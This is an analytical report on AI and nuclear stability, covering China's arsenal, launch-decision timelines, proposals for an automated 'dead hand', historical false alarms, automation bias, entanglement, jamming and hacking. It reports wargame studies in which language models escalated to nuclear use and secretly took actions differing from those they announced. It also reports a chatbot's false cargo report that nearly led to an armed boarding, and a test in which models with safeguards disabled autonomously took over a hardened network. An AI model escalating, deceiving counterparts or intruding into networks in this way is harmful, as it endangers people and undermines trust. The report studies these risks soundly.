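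Silos are one response to better sensors because they can absorb an attack even when their locations are known. Aiming two warheads at each of 320 silos would take 640 warheads, more than a third of those the United States has deployed. If China can launch on warning, the attacker might also hit empty silos, but China would risk launching on a false alarm.

China is also developing its force at sea. On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired what analysts believe was a JL-2 missile more than 7,200 km into the Pacific, the first test of the missile's full range. From waters near China, a missile with that range could reach Alaska, Hawaii and Guam but not the contiguous United States. The Pentagon believes that China has replaced its deployed JL-2s with the longer-range JL-3, so the test may not show the range of the missiles its submarines now carry.

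Explanations for China's nuclear build-up differ. Zhang argues that it is mainly a response to American counterforce weapons and missile defences, Beijing having come to see the United States as its main adversary in the years after 2011. Some American officials and analysts think China wants parity with the United States, the means to coerce its neighbours or a force for limited nuclear war. Beijing denies that its strategy has changed. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, attributes the troubled nuclear relationship more to widening gaps in perception than to deliberate design. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) treats China's motives as still uncertain.

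The timing is evidence against AI as the original cause. Zhang dates the decision on the new force's scale to Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015 and 2016, before most of the recent advances in AI. A more general concern about survival is a plausible motive and explains the submarines and mobile missiles well. But the same weapons could also give China more freedom to threaten its neighbours, so the hardware alone cannot establish China's motive.

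AI could still affect how far the build-up goes. Zhang expects that to depend heavily on which missile defences and counterforce weapons the United States builds. Noude cites the newspaper's judgment that fear of American AI could make China less willing to limit its arsenal. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, a government that trusts its second-strike capability is less likely to adopt AI in ways that could let a conflict escalate at machine speed.

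## Do faster weapons and faster analysis push leaders towards automated decisions?

A government that doubts its missiles would survive an attack may plan to launch them on warning of one. Faster weapons shorten the time for that decision, though moving the launcher closer usually shortens it more. AI could restore some of that time by speeding up analysis, or it could tempt governments to take people out of the process. There is no public evidence that any country lets AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But AI has already misled people at an earlier stage of military decision-making. In spring 2026, a chatbot got a ship's cargo wrong, and American forces prepared to board the ship.

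### The minutes in a nuclear decision

An infrared satellite can usually detect a large rocket within about a minute of launch. Officers at a warning centre then check that the sensor is working, look for the same launch on other sensors, and estimate how many missiles are coming and where they will land. If the threat looks real, they set up a conference with senior commanders and the head of government. In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear launch. The president chooses an option and confirms his or her identity with a code. Commanders then send a short order, and missile crews authenticate it and fire.

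The real timings are partly secret and would vary. Suppose that detection takes one minute, assessment four and setting up the conference three, and that sending the order, firing and getting the missiles clear of their silos takes five. The leader then has

time to decide = flight time − (1 + 4 + 3 + 5) = flight time − 13 minutes.

Faster software could shorten the assessment and the conference. The last column assumes that it saves four of those seven minutes.

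| Attack | Flight time | Time to decide | With faster analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 30 min | 17 min | 21 min |
| Intercontinental glider, if six minutes faster | 24 min | 11 min | 15 min |
| Submarine-launched missile from 2,500 km | 12 min | None | 3 min |
| Hypersonic missile from 1,500 km | 8 min | None | None |

Distance explains most of the difference between the first row and the last. An ordinary ballistic missile takes about nine minutes to fly 1,500 km, only a minute longer than the hypersonic one. Leaders have faced flight times this short since the Cold War, when submarines could fire from near an opponent's coast. Russian and Chinese leaders might also face launches from land in a neighbouring country.

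Gliders delay confirmation of an attack more than they shorten flight time. American officers look for agreement between two kinds of sensor, normally infrared satellites and radar. Radar can confirm a ballistic attack early, but it might not detect a glider until about three minutes before impact. In that case, a leader who wanted to launch before impact would have to rely on satellites alone, because waiting for radar confirmation would leave no time.

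The deadline applies only to weapons that the attack would destroy. A president who expects the submarines at sea to survive can wait, but waiting is harder if the missile is aimed at the capital, because the strike might kill the president and the others authorized to give the submarines orders. Most proposals for automation come from fear of that outcome.

### What 90 seconds could mean

Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Science wrote that AI could let the United States cut its decision-making process from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less, according to a New York Times review of Chinese studies cited by Stanciuc. This is a forecast about an opponent, and there is no public evidence that the United States has done it.

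If the 90 seconds start at launch, the claim is almost certainly wrong. An intercontinental missile's engines burn for about three minutes or more, and until they stop nobody can calculate reliably where the warheads will land. Detection alone could also take the full 90 seconds. The Pentagon's 2025 report on China's armed forces says that Chinese warning satellites can reportedly detect a launch within 90 seconds and get an alert to a command centre in three to four minutes.

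The claim is more plausible for the staff work in the middle. Software could match available weapons to targets and list the options in well under 90 seconds. The president would still have to choose among them and would control how long that took.

An American president would gain little from such speed in retaliation, because the submarines can fire later. It would be more useful for attacking mobile launchers. If satellites spot a launcher leaving its base at 60 km/h, approval takes 15 minutes and a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher could be up to 45 km away by then. Cutting approval to 90 seconds reduces this to 31.5 km, which halves the area the attacker has to cover. With a missile that arrives in eight minutes, the same cut reduces the distance from 23 km to 9.5 km and the area almost sixfold. Faster decisions therefore help an attacker much more if it also has faster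 or closer weapons, and Chinese planners have some reason to worry about the combination even if the figure of 90 seconds is a guess.

That worry could itself lead Chinese commanders to disperse or launch sooner.

### AI in nuclear command and control

The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) says the US, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to bring AI into nuclear command and control to process more information faster. The association is an advocacy group, and its editorial names no specific system in any of the three countries. Little more detail is publicly known.

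American officials have been the most open. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions, which is also official policy. The Pentagon is adopting AI faster in its conventional forces. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes a January 2026 strategy to make the military "AI-first", with software supporting decisions from campaign planning to the final steps of a strike. Nuclear and conventional forces share sensors and networks, so software built for conventional forces could affect the information a president receives in a nuclear crisis.

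Russia has the best-known automated system, described below, but it dates from the 1980s and there is no public evidence that it uses machine learning. Software that checks alarms quickly would clearly be useful for China's work on launch on warning, but it is not known outside China whether Chinese warning centres have such software.

A rule that humans must make the final decision does not cover these earlier stages. Software that classifies a flash as a missile, or leaves an option off a list, can largely determine the outcome even if a person still gives the order. The Arms Control Association warns that commanders under pressure may get a list of responses that omits more creative solutions. The Cuban Missile Crisis suggests why leaving out options matters. Most of President Kennedy's advisers first favoured an air strike, and the blockade he eventually chose won support only over several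 days of argument.

### Perimeter and the case for an American "dead hand"

Soviet leaders worried that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation, so the Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", which entered service in 1985. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how it worked. Leaders would switch the system on in a crisis. It would look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and check whether its links to the military leadership still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

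Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter, but the one they built left the last step to officers. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system still existed.

Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely. A Soviet leader facing a doubtful alarm could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the alarm proved real. But Moscow kept the system secret, so it did little to deter an American attack.

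Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American counterpart in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019). They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and AI were shortening the time from detection to impact so much that a president might be unable to respond. They concluded that the United States might need an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" that could detect an attack, decide on a response and direct the forces. They repeated the argument in 2024.

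They have a point about the shortest flights, because the table shows that leaders would have no time to decide about a missile fired from 1,500 km away, even with faster analysis. Automation might also make threats more convincing. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. In the simple model of striking first, a rival who is certain of retaliation faces a higher F.

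The 2019 article did not persuade the American military. Soon after it appeared, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre and supported using AI almost everywhere else, said nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause.

Automated launch systems would be very hard to test adequately. If a system had a one-in-a-million chance of launching by mistake on any given day, the chance over 30 years would be about 1.1 per cent. At one in 100,000 it would be about 10 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the daily risk was below one in a million, engineers would need about three million days without a failure, or 8,200 years. They could simulate days much faster, but the simulations would include only the kinds of false alarm they had thought of.

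The United States also has less need for such a system than Soviet leaders thought they had. Its submarines would survive an attack on Washington, the law provides successors to the president, and aircraft can relay orders if ground stations are destroyed. A successor might be hard to find and slow to act, but submarines at sea could still retaliate after an hour's delay. Better protecting the successors and communication links would address much of Lowther and McGiffin's concern without the risk of an automatic launch.

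### False alarms and the people who doubted them

Cold War warning systems produced several alarms that a fully automatic system might have acted on. In November 1979 a simulated attack from a training exercise appeared on live American displays as a large Soviet strike. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made the displays show missiles that did not exist. In both cases officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no attack.

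The Soviet alarm of September 1983 was more dangerous because the error came from the satellites themselves, which registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported the alert as a false alarm, though he was not sure. He did so partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. Ground radars later detected nothing. In January 1995 Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket, and the alert reached President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before officers decided that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crew.

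Independent sensors helped in most of these cases, and a short calculation shows how much. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that an attack is under way during a tense hour. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of hours without one. If it reports an attack, the chance that the attack is real is

(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9 per cent.

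If a second, independent sensor agrees, the chance rises from about 9 per cent to 91 per cent. If it detects nothing, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. Waiting a few minutes for the second sensor therefore reduces uncertainty far more than thinking further about the first sensor's reading. AI can help by comparing the sensors sooner. But two programs that analyse the same satellite image still rely on one sensor, and if they share a flaw, their agreement leaves the chance close to 9 per cent.

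People are not always the safer part of the system. A human mistake let the exercise data reach live displays in 1979, and a different officer might have judged differently in 1983. Software trained on simulated attacks might also have rejected a strike of five missiles as implausible. But Petrov's reasoning would be less reliable today, whether a person or a machine applied it, because an attacker could sensibly start a war with a few fast, accurate missiles aimed at leaders and command posts.

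The known cases are also a biased sample. They all ended well, and people may have kept the closest calls secret.

### How people treat a machine's advice

Automation bias can lead people to miss problems that a machine does not flag and to follow its bad advice despite evidence against it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both mistakes in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They had students carry out a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it responded about 59 per cent of the time, compared with about 97 per cent for students who had the same instruments but no aid. Many students also followed the aid's wrong recommendations, although other instruments that they knew to be accurate contradicted them.

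Trained crews make mistakes similar to those of students in a laboratory, who have less training than missile-warning officers and far less at stake. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen, after the system misidentified friendly aircraft as missiles. The crews had very little time to question the identification.

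People can also trust a machine too little. Trinkunas and Lin cite Michael Horowitz's 2026 essay on AI in the same roundtable, which argues that users of a new technology swing between irrational scepticism and overconfidence. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). In their experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from a person or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

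That pattern is a problem in nuclear crises because leaders are likely to be in the group with a little knowledge. Officers can train with the software for years, but a president may attend a few briefings and then see its output for the first time during an emergency. Training reduces the problem only if it includes cases where the machine is wrong, because people get less practice at noticing real errors when those errors are rare.

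### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested how language models behave in a crisis. According to Payne's summary of two studies from 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts, while Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a US-China scenario and easily swayed by how the researchers framed it. The models tested are now old, and most of the tests did not let a reputation build up over many moves.

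Payne, a strategist at King's College London, ran a longer game with three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, one with better technology and the other with stronger conventional forces and a tendency to take risks.

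In each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced an intended action and secretly chose an actual one, which could differ from the announced one. The actions ranged from complete surrender through conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war. A random rule occasionally replaced an action with a more escalatory one, and only the player whose action was replaced knew this was an accident.

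At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, or 20 of the 21. In 76 per cent, at least one threatened a strategic nuclear strike. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
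| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column represents only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule escalated choices that were already extreme, although some of the paper's footnotes describe these outcomes as deliberate. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. Opponents reduced their level of escalation after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks.

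Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour a great deal. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost all four games against other models. In games with a fixed final turn, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six out of eight. If deadlines made no difference, a split in wins at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time. The change in nuclear use is harder to dismiss as chance, but Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the effect of the deadline cannot be fully separated from the effect of the scenario.

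These results provide little evidence about the effect of having eight minutes to decide instead of 30. The deadline limited the number of turns, not the time a model had to think in each one. It also meant that a player who launched on the last turn never faced the response, as a real leader would. The scenarios encouraged boldness in other ways too, for example with the warning to a player that "this opportunity may not come again", and every game had a winner.

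The study had no human players, so it cannot show that people would have been more restrained in the same game. Playing a ruthless leader in a story is also a different task from advising a real one, and developers have since replaced all three models. Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. GPT-5.2's change of behaviour is probably the most important result for military buyers. A model that looks cautious in one test may not be cautious in another, so a test without deadlines is poor evidence of how a model would advise a government facing one.

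### The false report about a Chinese ship

A real case in 2026 involved a much more ordinary use of a language model. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported it for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

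The report began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. According to Schuler's account of the CNN story, the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like the product of normal analysis.

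Military aircraft were already in the air, and two of CNN's four anonymous sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board. Officials then examined the underlying intelligence more closely, found the mistake and called off the operation. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) notes that CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

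Neither government appears to have given a public account since. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Feng's article in the state-run Global Times quotes Chinese academics rather than officials. One, Shen Yi of Fudan University, blamed the risk on putting speed before verification. The story therefore relies on anonymous sources, though there are four of them and the details are specific.

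One source said the false report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, goes further and treats the episode as a possible route to human extinction. That skips several steps, because the crew would have had to resist or Beijing to retaliate, and both governments would then have had to keep escalating. In 1993 American intelligence wrongly claimed that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying chemical-weapons ingredients to Iran. After a weeks-long standoff, inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. The 2026 boarding would have been riskier because it would have been armed and taken place during a regional war.

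The *Yinhe* incident also shows that analysts could make this kind of mistake without AI. AI made it easier for one person to produce a convincing report quickly, and harder for readers to notice how little evidence supported it. A second use of AI improved the presentation but added no evidence, just as running a second program on the same satellite image would add none. CNN found no single standard for verifying AI-generated information across the US military and intelligence agencies. According to Trinkunas and Lin, software trained on public data and software trained on classified data may also produce different conclusions, and neither may be able to explain how it reached them.

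Biddle rightly stresses that the model worked under direct human supervision. People were involved at every stage, and most passed the error on. People caught it only because the operation took long enough for someone to go back to the original intelligence. An officer with four minutes to assess a missile alarm would not have time to do that.

### Whether AI could give leaders more time

In the timeline, faster analysis leaves more time for a decision, so AI need not rush leaders. They could use the four minutes it saves in the table to wait for data from a second sensor or call the other government. But whether they get those minutes depends on military procedures. If a military plans as though analysis is instant, it may set an earlier deadline, and the leader gains no time.

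Competition makes automated decisions more likely in forces that benefit from acting first. Air defence crews facing hypersonic missiles have little choice but to automate much of their work, and an attacker hunting mobile launchers benefits from every minute saved. But a country with an arsenal that can survive a first strike loses little by retaliating slowly. The pressure to automate retaliation therefore falls mainly on countries with small or exposed arsenals, which may also have fewer satellites and radars to check an alarm against.

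AI could help more by providing warning before a launch. Software that detects unusual fuel deliveries, troop movements or radio traffic might give a government days of warning, which would be far more useful than four minutes at the end. But the warning could also tempt that government to strike first, and it is useful only if leaders believe it. American intelligence agencies warned for months that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine in 2022, but several European governments doubted it despite having access to much of the same evidence.

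## Could jamming, hacking or an ambiguous missile trigger nuclear escalation by mistake?

A leader with a few minutes to judge an alarm depends on satellites, radars and networks that an enemy may already be attacking. Even if the enemy only wants to win a conventional battle, the attack could look like the start of a nuclear war. It could trigger nuclear escalation by mistake, but several people would have to misjudge events in a row. Since 2024, attackers have hit or come close to parts of two countries' nuclear forces, and neither country responded with nuclear weapons.

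### How nuclear and conventional forces became entangled

Nuclear-conventional entanglement means that nuclear and non-nuclear forces share satellites, radars, networks or missile types, so that an attack on one affects the other. The best-known account of the danger is *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018) by Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank.

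American early-warning satellites are the clearest example. They detect nuclear missiles aimed at the United States, but they also detect conventional missiles and alert the defences that try to shoot them down. General Whiting, the head of US Space Command, told senators in 2026 that missile warning was among the space services that supported recent American operations, including those against Iran.

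Russia and China have shared systems too, though they reveal less about them. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) points out that Russia's warning radars also track objects in space. The United States might therefore attack them in a conventional war to protect its own satellites. Some Chinese missile bases are responsible for both nuclear and conventional brigades.

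During the Cold War, an attacker generally needed nuclear weapons to destroy nuclear command-and-control systems, so an attack on them would have left little doubt about what was happening. Precise conventional missiles, anti-satellite weapons and hacking have changed that. The United States also has fewer spares than it did then. Acton (2018), in *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review*, expected it to end up with only six satellites for detecting a nuclear attack and four for communicating with nuclear forces. In 2014, the general then running Space Command said that losing one warning satellite could end continuous monitoring of all potential launches. The United States has since begun adding satellites in lower orbits, which should make losing any one of them less serious.

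Acton describes three ways in which a conventional attack on shared systems could lead to nuclear war. In one, Russia or China might think that the United States was about to destroy its nuclear forces, and feel pressure to use them first. In another, the United States, which has less reason to fear being disarmed, might think that a nuclear attack was imminent. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning".

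Acton calls the remaining possibility the "damage-limitation window". If nuclear war breaks out, the United States plans to destroy as many enemy missiles as it can before they launch, and it needs satellites and networks to find them. If it were losing these systems, officials might think they had to strike now or give up the option. In the simple model of striking first, F would be lower today than tomorrow. Acton doubts that such a strike could disarm Russia or China, but leaders might not understand how badly it would fail.

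### Jamming a warning satellite

Suppose the United States and China are fighting over Taiwan, and China fires conventional missiles at American air bases in Japan. American satellites detect the launches, and interceptors stop many of the missiles. Chinese commanders decide to jam a satellite so that more missiles get through.

The warning satellite, about 36,000 km above the equator, detects heat, so radio noise cannot blind its sensor. A jammer would have to attack its radio links by drowning out the signal near a ground station or sending noise up to the satellite's receiver. A laser could dazzle the sensor itself, and Acton reported in 2018 that Russia was developing one for use against American warning satellites. Jamming of satellite navigation is far more common, but it affects receivers on the ground, not the satellites. Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops,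 GPS jamming also rises* (2026) calls it "rampant", and nobody has treated it as preparation for a nuclear strike.

When the data stop, American officers lose their view of both the conventional battle and China's nuclear missile silos, because a satellite at that height covers about 40 per cent of Earth's surface. They may not know at first whether the satellite has a fault, and they would not be able to tell from jamming alone what China plans to do next.

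What they infer depends on why they think China would jam the satellite. Suppose the president puts the chance of an imminent Chinese nuclear attack at 1 per cent, and thinks China would jam the satellite before 90 per cent of such attacks. If the president also thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that China would jam it for purely conventional reasons, the jamming raises the estimate only to

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.6) ≈ 1.5 per cent.

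If the president puts the chance of jamming for conventional reasons at only 5 per cent, the estimate rises to 15 per cent.

Suppose a radar then reports incoming missiles. As in the earlier example, it detects 99 per cent of attacks and has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm. The estimated probability of an attack rises to 60 per cent if it was 1.5 per cent before the report, or to 95 per cent if it was 15 per cent. A working satellite that detected no launch would normally bring the estimate down to about 1 per cent. The jamming has removed that check, so it makes a later false alarm much more dangerous even if it causes little concern by itself.

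Acton and colleagues expect the United States to respond by protecting its remaining satellites, perhaps by attacking the weapons that threaten them. That could mean bombing targets deeper inside China than before. China might then fear for its nuclear forces and move its mobile missiles out of their bases, which American analysts could mistake for preparation to fire them.

Any of these steps might not happen. The jamming may stop, or officers may still have data from another satellite. The president also has a strong reason to wait, because American submarines could retaliate after an attack. If the chain had five steps and each had a one-in-three chance, all five would happen only about 0.4 per cent of the time, which is a small but still worrying risk.

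American jamming of a Chinese satellite could be more dangerous, since China has a smaller arsenal and is developing the ability to launch on warning. Conventional gliders would give the United States a new reason to jam warning satellites. Acton (2019) explains in *For Better or for Worse* that these satellites would probably be the best existing means of detecting a glider launch, because ballistic missile radars would largely miss the gliders. Russian and Chinese warning satellites would therefore become useful targets in a conventional war, where they may have had no role before. The American gliders are not yet operational, so this is mostly a future problem.

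China might also have too much confidence in software that checks alarms. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* describes Chinese optimism that AI can distinguish real alarms from false ones. It warns that this optimism, along with interest in merging data from different sensors, could undermine the requirement that two independent kinds of sensor agree. If jamming has cut off one kind of sensor, software cannot replace the missing evidence.

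Governments may not be well prepared for these situations. According to Acton and colleagues, officials and experts in China and Russia do not generally regard accidental escalation as a serious risk. This view makes accidental escalation more likely, because leaders who think an opponent acts only by design will tend to assume the worst about an ambiguous event. Wan (2026), in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, finds that national policies still lack a thorough examination of the risks from growing interaction between nuclear and non-nuclear forces.

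### What a missile carries and where it will land

Satellites and radars can detect a missile, but they generally can't show whether its warhead is nuclear. *Assessing the Dangers* (Klare, 2023) describes China's DF-17 hypersonic glider as able to carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Missiles that aren't hypersonic weapons create the same ambiguity. Russia's Iskander and many cruise missiles can carry either kind of warhead, and China's DF-26 ballistic missile reportedly can too.

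A glider's destination is also uncertain, unlike that of most ballistic missiles. Wright and Tracy's figures suggest that a glider at Mach 15 with 3,000 km left to fly could turn 30 degrees and land roughly 750 km to either side of its original course. The possible landing zone would be wide enough to include both Beijing and Shanghai. It would be narrower for slower, shorter-range gliders such as the DF-17 and the American Dark Eagle.

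Even a defender that correctly predicts where a missile will land may not know the purpose of the attack, because some bases and ports hold both nuclear and conventional forces.

| What the defender wants to know | Ballistic missile | Cruise missile | Boost-glide missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the warhead nuclear? | Often unclear | Often unclear | Often unclear |
| Where will it land? | Fairly clear once the engine stops | Unclear | Unclear until late in flight |
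| Is it aimed at nuclear forces? | Unclear at shared bases | Unclear | Unclear |

Cruise missiles can change course even more freely than gliders, but most are much slower, and early-warning satellites are less likely to detect their launch. A glider's launch is easy to detect but its destination is uncertain, which could make it more alarming than a ballistic or cruise missile. Software that predicts a glider's path may narrow the possible destinations, but a wrong prediction given with high confidence would be worse than no prediction.

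A defender that can absorb the attack can simply wait to find out, since nobody would mistake a nuclear explosion for a conventional one.

Ambiguity also matters before launch. Suppose one in ten DF-26 launchers carries a nuclear warhead, and American forces destroy 20 launchers without knowing which are which. The chance that they destroy at least one nuclear missile is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 per cent.

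Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* quotes Acton's view that this would be "extremely escalatory" from a Chinese perspective. Ordinary ballistic missiles create this problem at least as much as gliders do. China may not want to solve it, because the risk of hitting a nuclear missile could deter the United States from attacking the conventional ones.

Klare also worries that a country hit by early hypersonic strikes on its radars and command centres could take them for the start of a nuclear attack. A fast ballistic missile that hit the same radars would create the same risk.

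### Intrusion into command networks

Hacking makes it harder to tell whether an attack has taken place. Acton and colleagues note that a government may mistake code designed only to collect intelligence for code designed to do damage. The two can look alike because both need access to the system, and an intruder who came to read messages may later be able to block them.

The timing is also misleading. Suppose technicians at a warning centre find foreign code during a crisis. It may have been there for three years, and they probably found it now because the crisis made them look harder. They can disconnect the affected computers and lose some warning data, or leave them running and risk sabotage. A leader told that "the enemy is in our warning network" may not hear the technical details that make the discovery less frightening.

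AI could make intrusions more common. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a test on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models took control of the target systems without human help in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the faster successful model typically took about 15 hours and cost $168 per run.

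This result doesn't show that AI can enter a nuclear command network. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, and nobody was monitoring the network or responding to the attack. A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended. The network was small, and its software lacked recent security updates.

Nuclear networks are harder to reach. Governments generally keep them off the internet, limit physical access and use specialised equipment, some of it very old. One American nuclear communications system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. An attacker who took over an administrator's account would still have to do much more to produce a valid launch order. But isolated systems can still be attacked. The Stuxnet virus, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant whose control systems were not connected to the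 internet.

The test is more relevant to ordinary military and contractor networks, which have more connections and more users. An attacker might enter one of these to disrupt supplies, and the victim might then find that it also handled data for nuclear forces. If AI lets many more groups break in, governments will also find it harder to tell a rival's military from a criminal gang. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses, so the number of successful intrusions will not necessarily keep rising. But a mistaken belief that someone has entered a nuclear network could still cause a crisis.

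### A suspected break in encryption

If an opponent repeatedly seems to know where a country's submarines are going, the country's leader might conclude that the opponent can read its encrypted messages. But a spy, a careless radio operator or better underwater sensors could also explain this, and the opponent will not say which.

The suspicion matters most if it changes the leader's view of what the opponent could do. Reading submarine orders might show the opponent where to search, while reading diplomatic messages would not help it destroy missiles. Forging orders would be more alarming than reading them, because false orders could confuse or delay retaliation. A leader who believed the opponent could read or forge orders to nuclear forces would think it had a lower F, and might raise r, the estimated chance of attack.

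A government could easily infer too much from an announcement like the American agencies' warning of December 2026. Such announcements concern particular encryption methods, which nuclear forces may not use, and breaking one code would not be enough to launch or stop a missile. But a head of government might not know which methods protect which messages, and even the experts may need days to find out.

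History suggests that governments often fail to notice when their codes have been broken. In the Second World War, the German navy repeatedly investigated whether the Allies were reading its Enigma messages and wrongly decided that the system was secure. In the Cold War, the American sailor John Walker sold naval encryption keys to the Soviet Union for about 17 years, which gave the Soviets access to secret American messages. This caused no crisis at the time because the US government did not know about it. A false suspicion that codes have been broken could be more dangerous than a real break that stays hidden.

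Precautions against jamming and hacking could also cause alarm. A government might suddenly change its encryption keys, stop transmitting or give local commanders more authority in case orders cannot reach them. Its opponent would see unfamiliar signals followed by silence, which it might also see before an attack. NATO's Able Archer exercise in November 1983 included new message formats and periods of radio silence, and some Soviet forces went on higher alert. Historians still disagree about how seriously Moscow feared a real attack.

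### Attacks on nuclear forces since 2024

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia. A few days later Ukraine attacked another near Orsk, about 1,500 km from Ukrainian territory. American officials told Kyiv they were worried. Russia's published nuclear policy at the time allowed it to use nuclear weapons after attacks on sites whose loss would disrupt its nuclear response. The strikes arguably met that condition, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons.

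On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 drones smuggled into Russia in lorries. Ukraine said the drones could switch to AI guidance if they lost their signal. It claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and half of those destroyed. Some were Tu-95s, which can carry nuclear cruise missiles but had also been firing conventional ones at Ukraine. This dual role is a good example of entanglement, because it gave Ukraine an obvious conventional reason to attack part of Russia's nuclear force. Russia responded with large conventional missile and drone attacks.

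India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Both countries used missiles and drones. Indian missiles hit Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan retaliated with conventional weapons, and the two countries agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May. Earlier, in March 2022, India had launched an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake, and Pakistan tracked it but did not fire back.

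These cases are good evidence against the idea that any attack on a nuclear-related target will trigger nuclear war almost automatically. Leaders had time to consider who was attacking and why, and their written conditions for nuclear use did not compel them to launch. The cases also fit the tentative view in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* that countries can use new weapons to considerable effect without causing nuclear escalation.

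But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had reason not to treat the Ukrainian strikes as preparation for a nuclear attack. Russia could have worried that the United States would exploit the damage, but American forces weren't fighting Russia directly, and Russia still had other radars, as well as missiles and submarines that Ukraine had not hit. Russia would have found the same strikes much harder to dismiss during a war with NATO.

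The conflict between India and Pakistan is a closer test, since both have nuclear weapons. But neither is known to rely on launch on warning, and analysts generally believe that both keep many warheads separate from their missiles in peacetime. A false alarm would therefore have been less likely to produce an immediate launch than in a war between the United States and Russia. The fighting also ended quickly, before either side suffered a major defeat.

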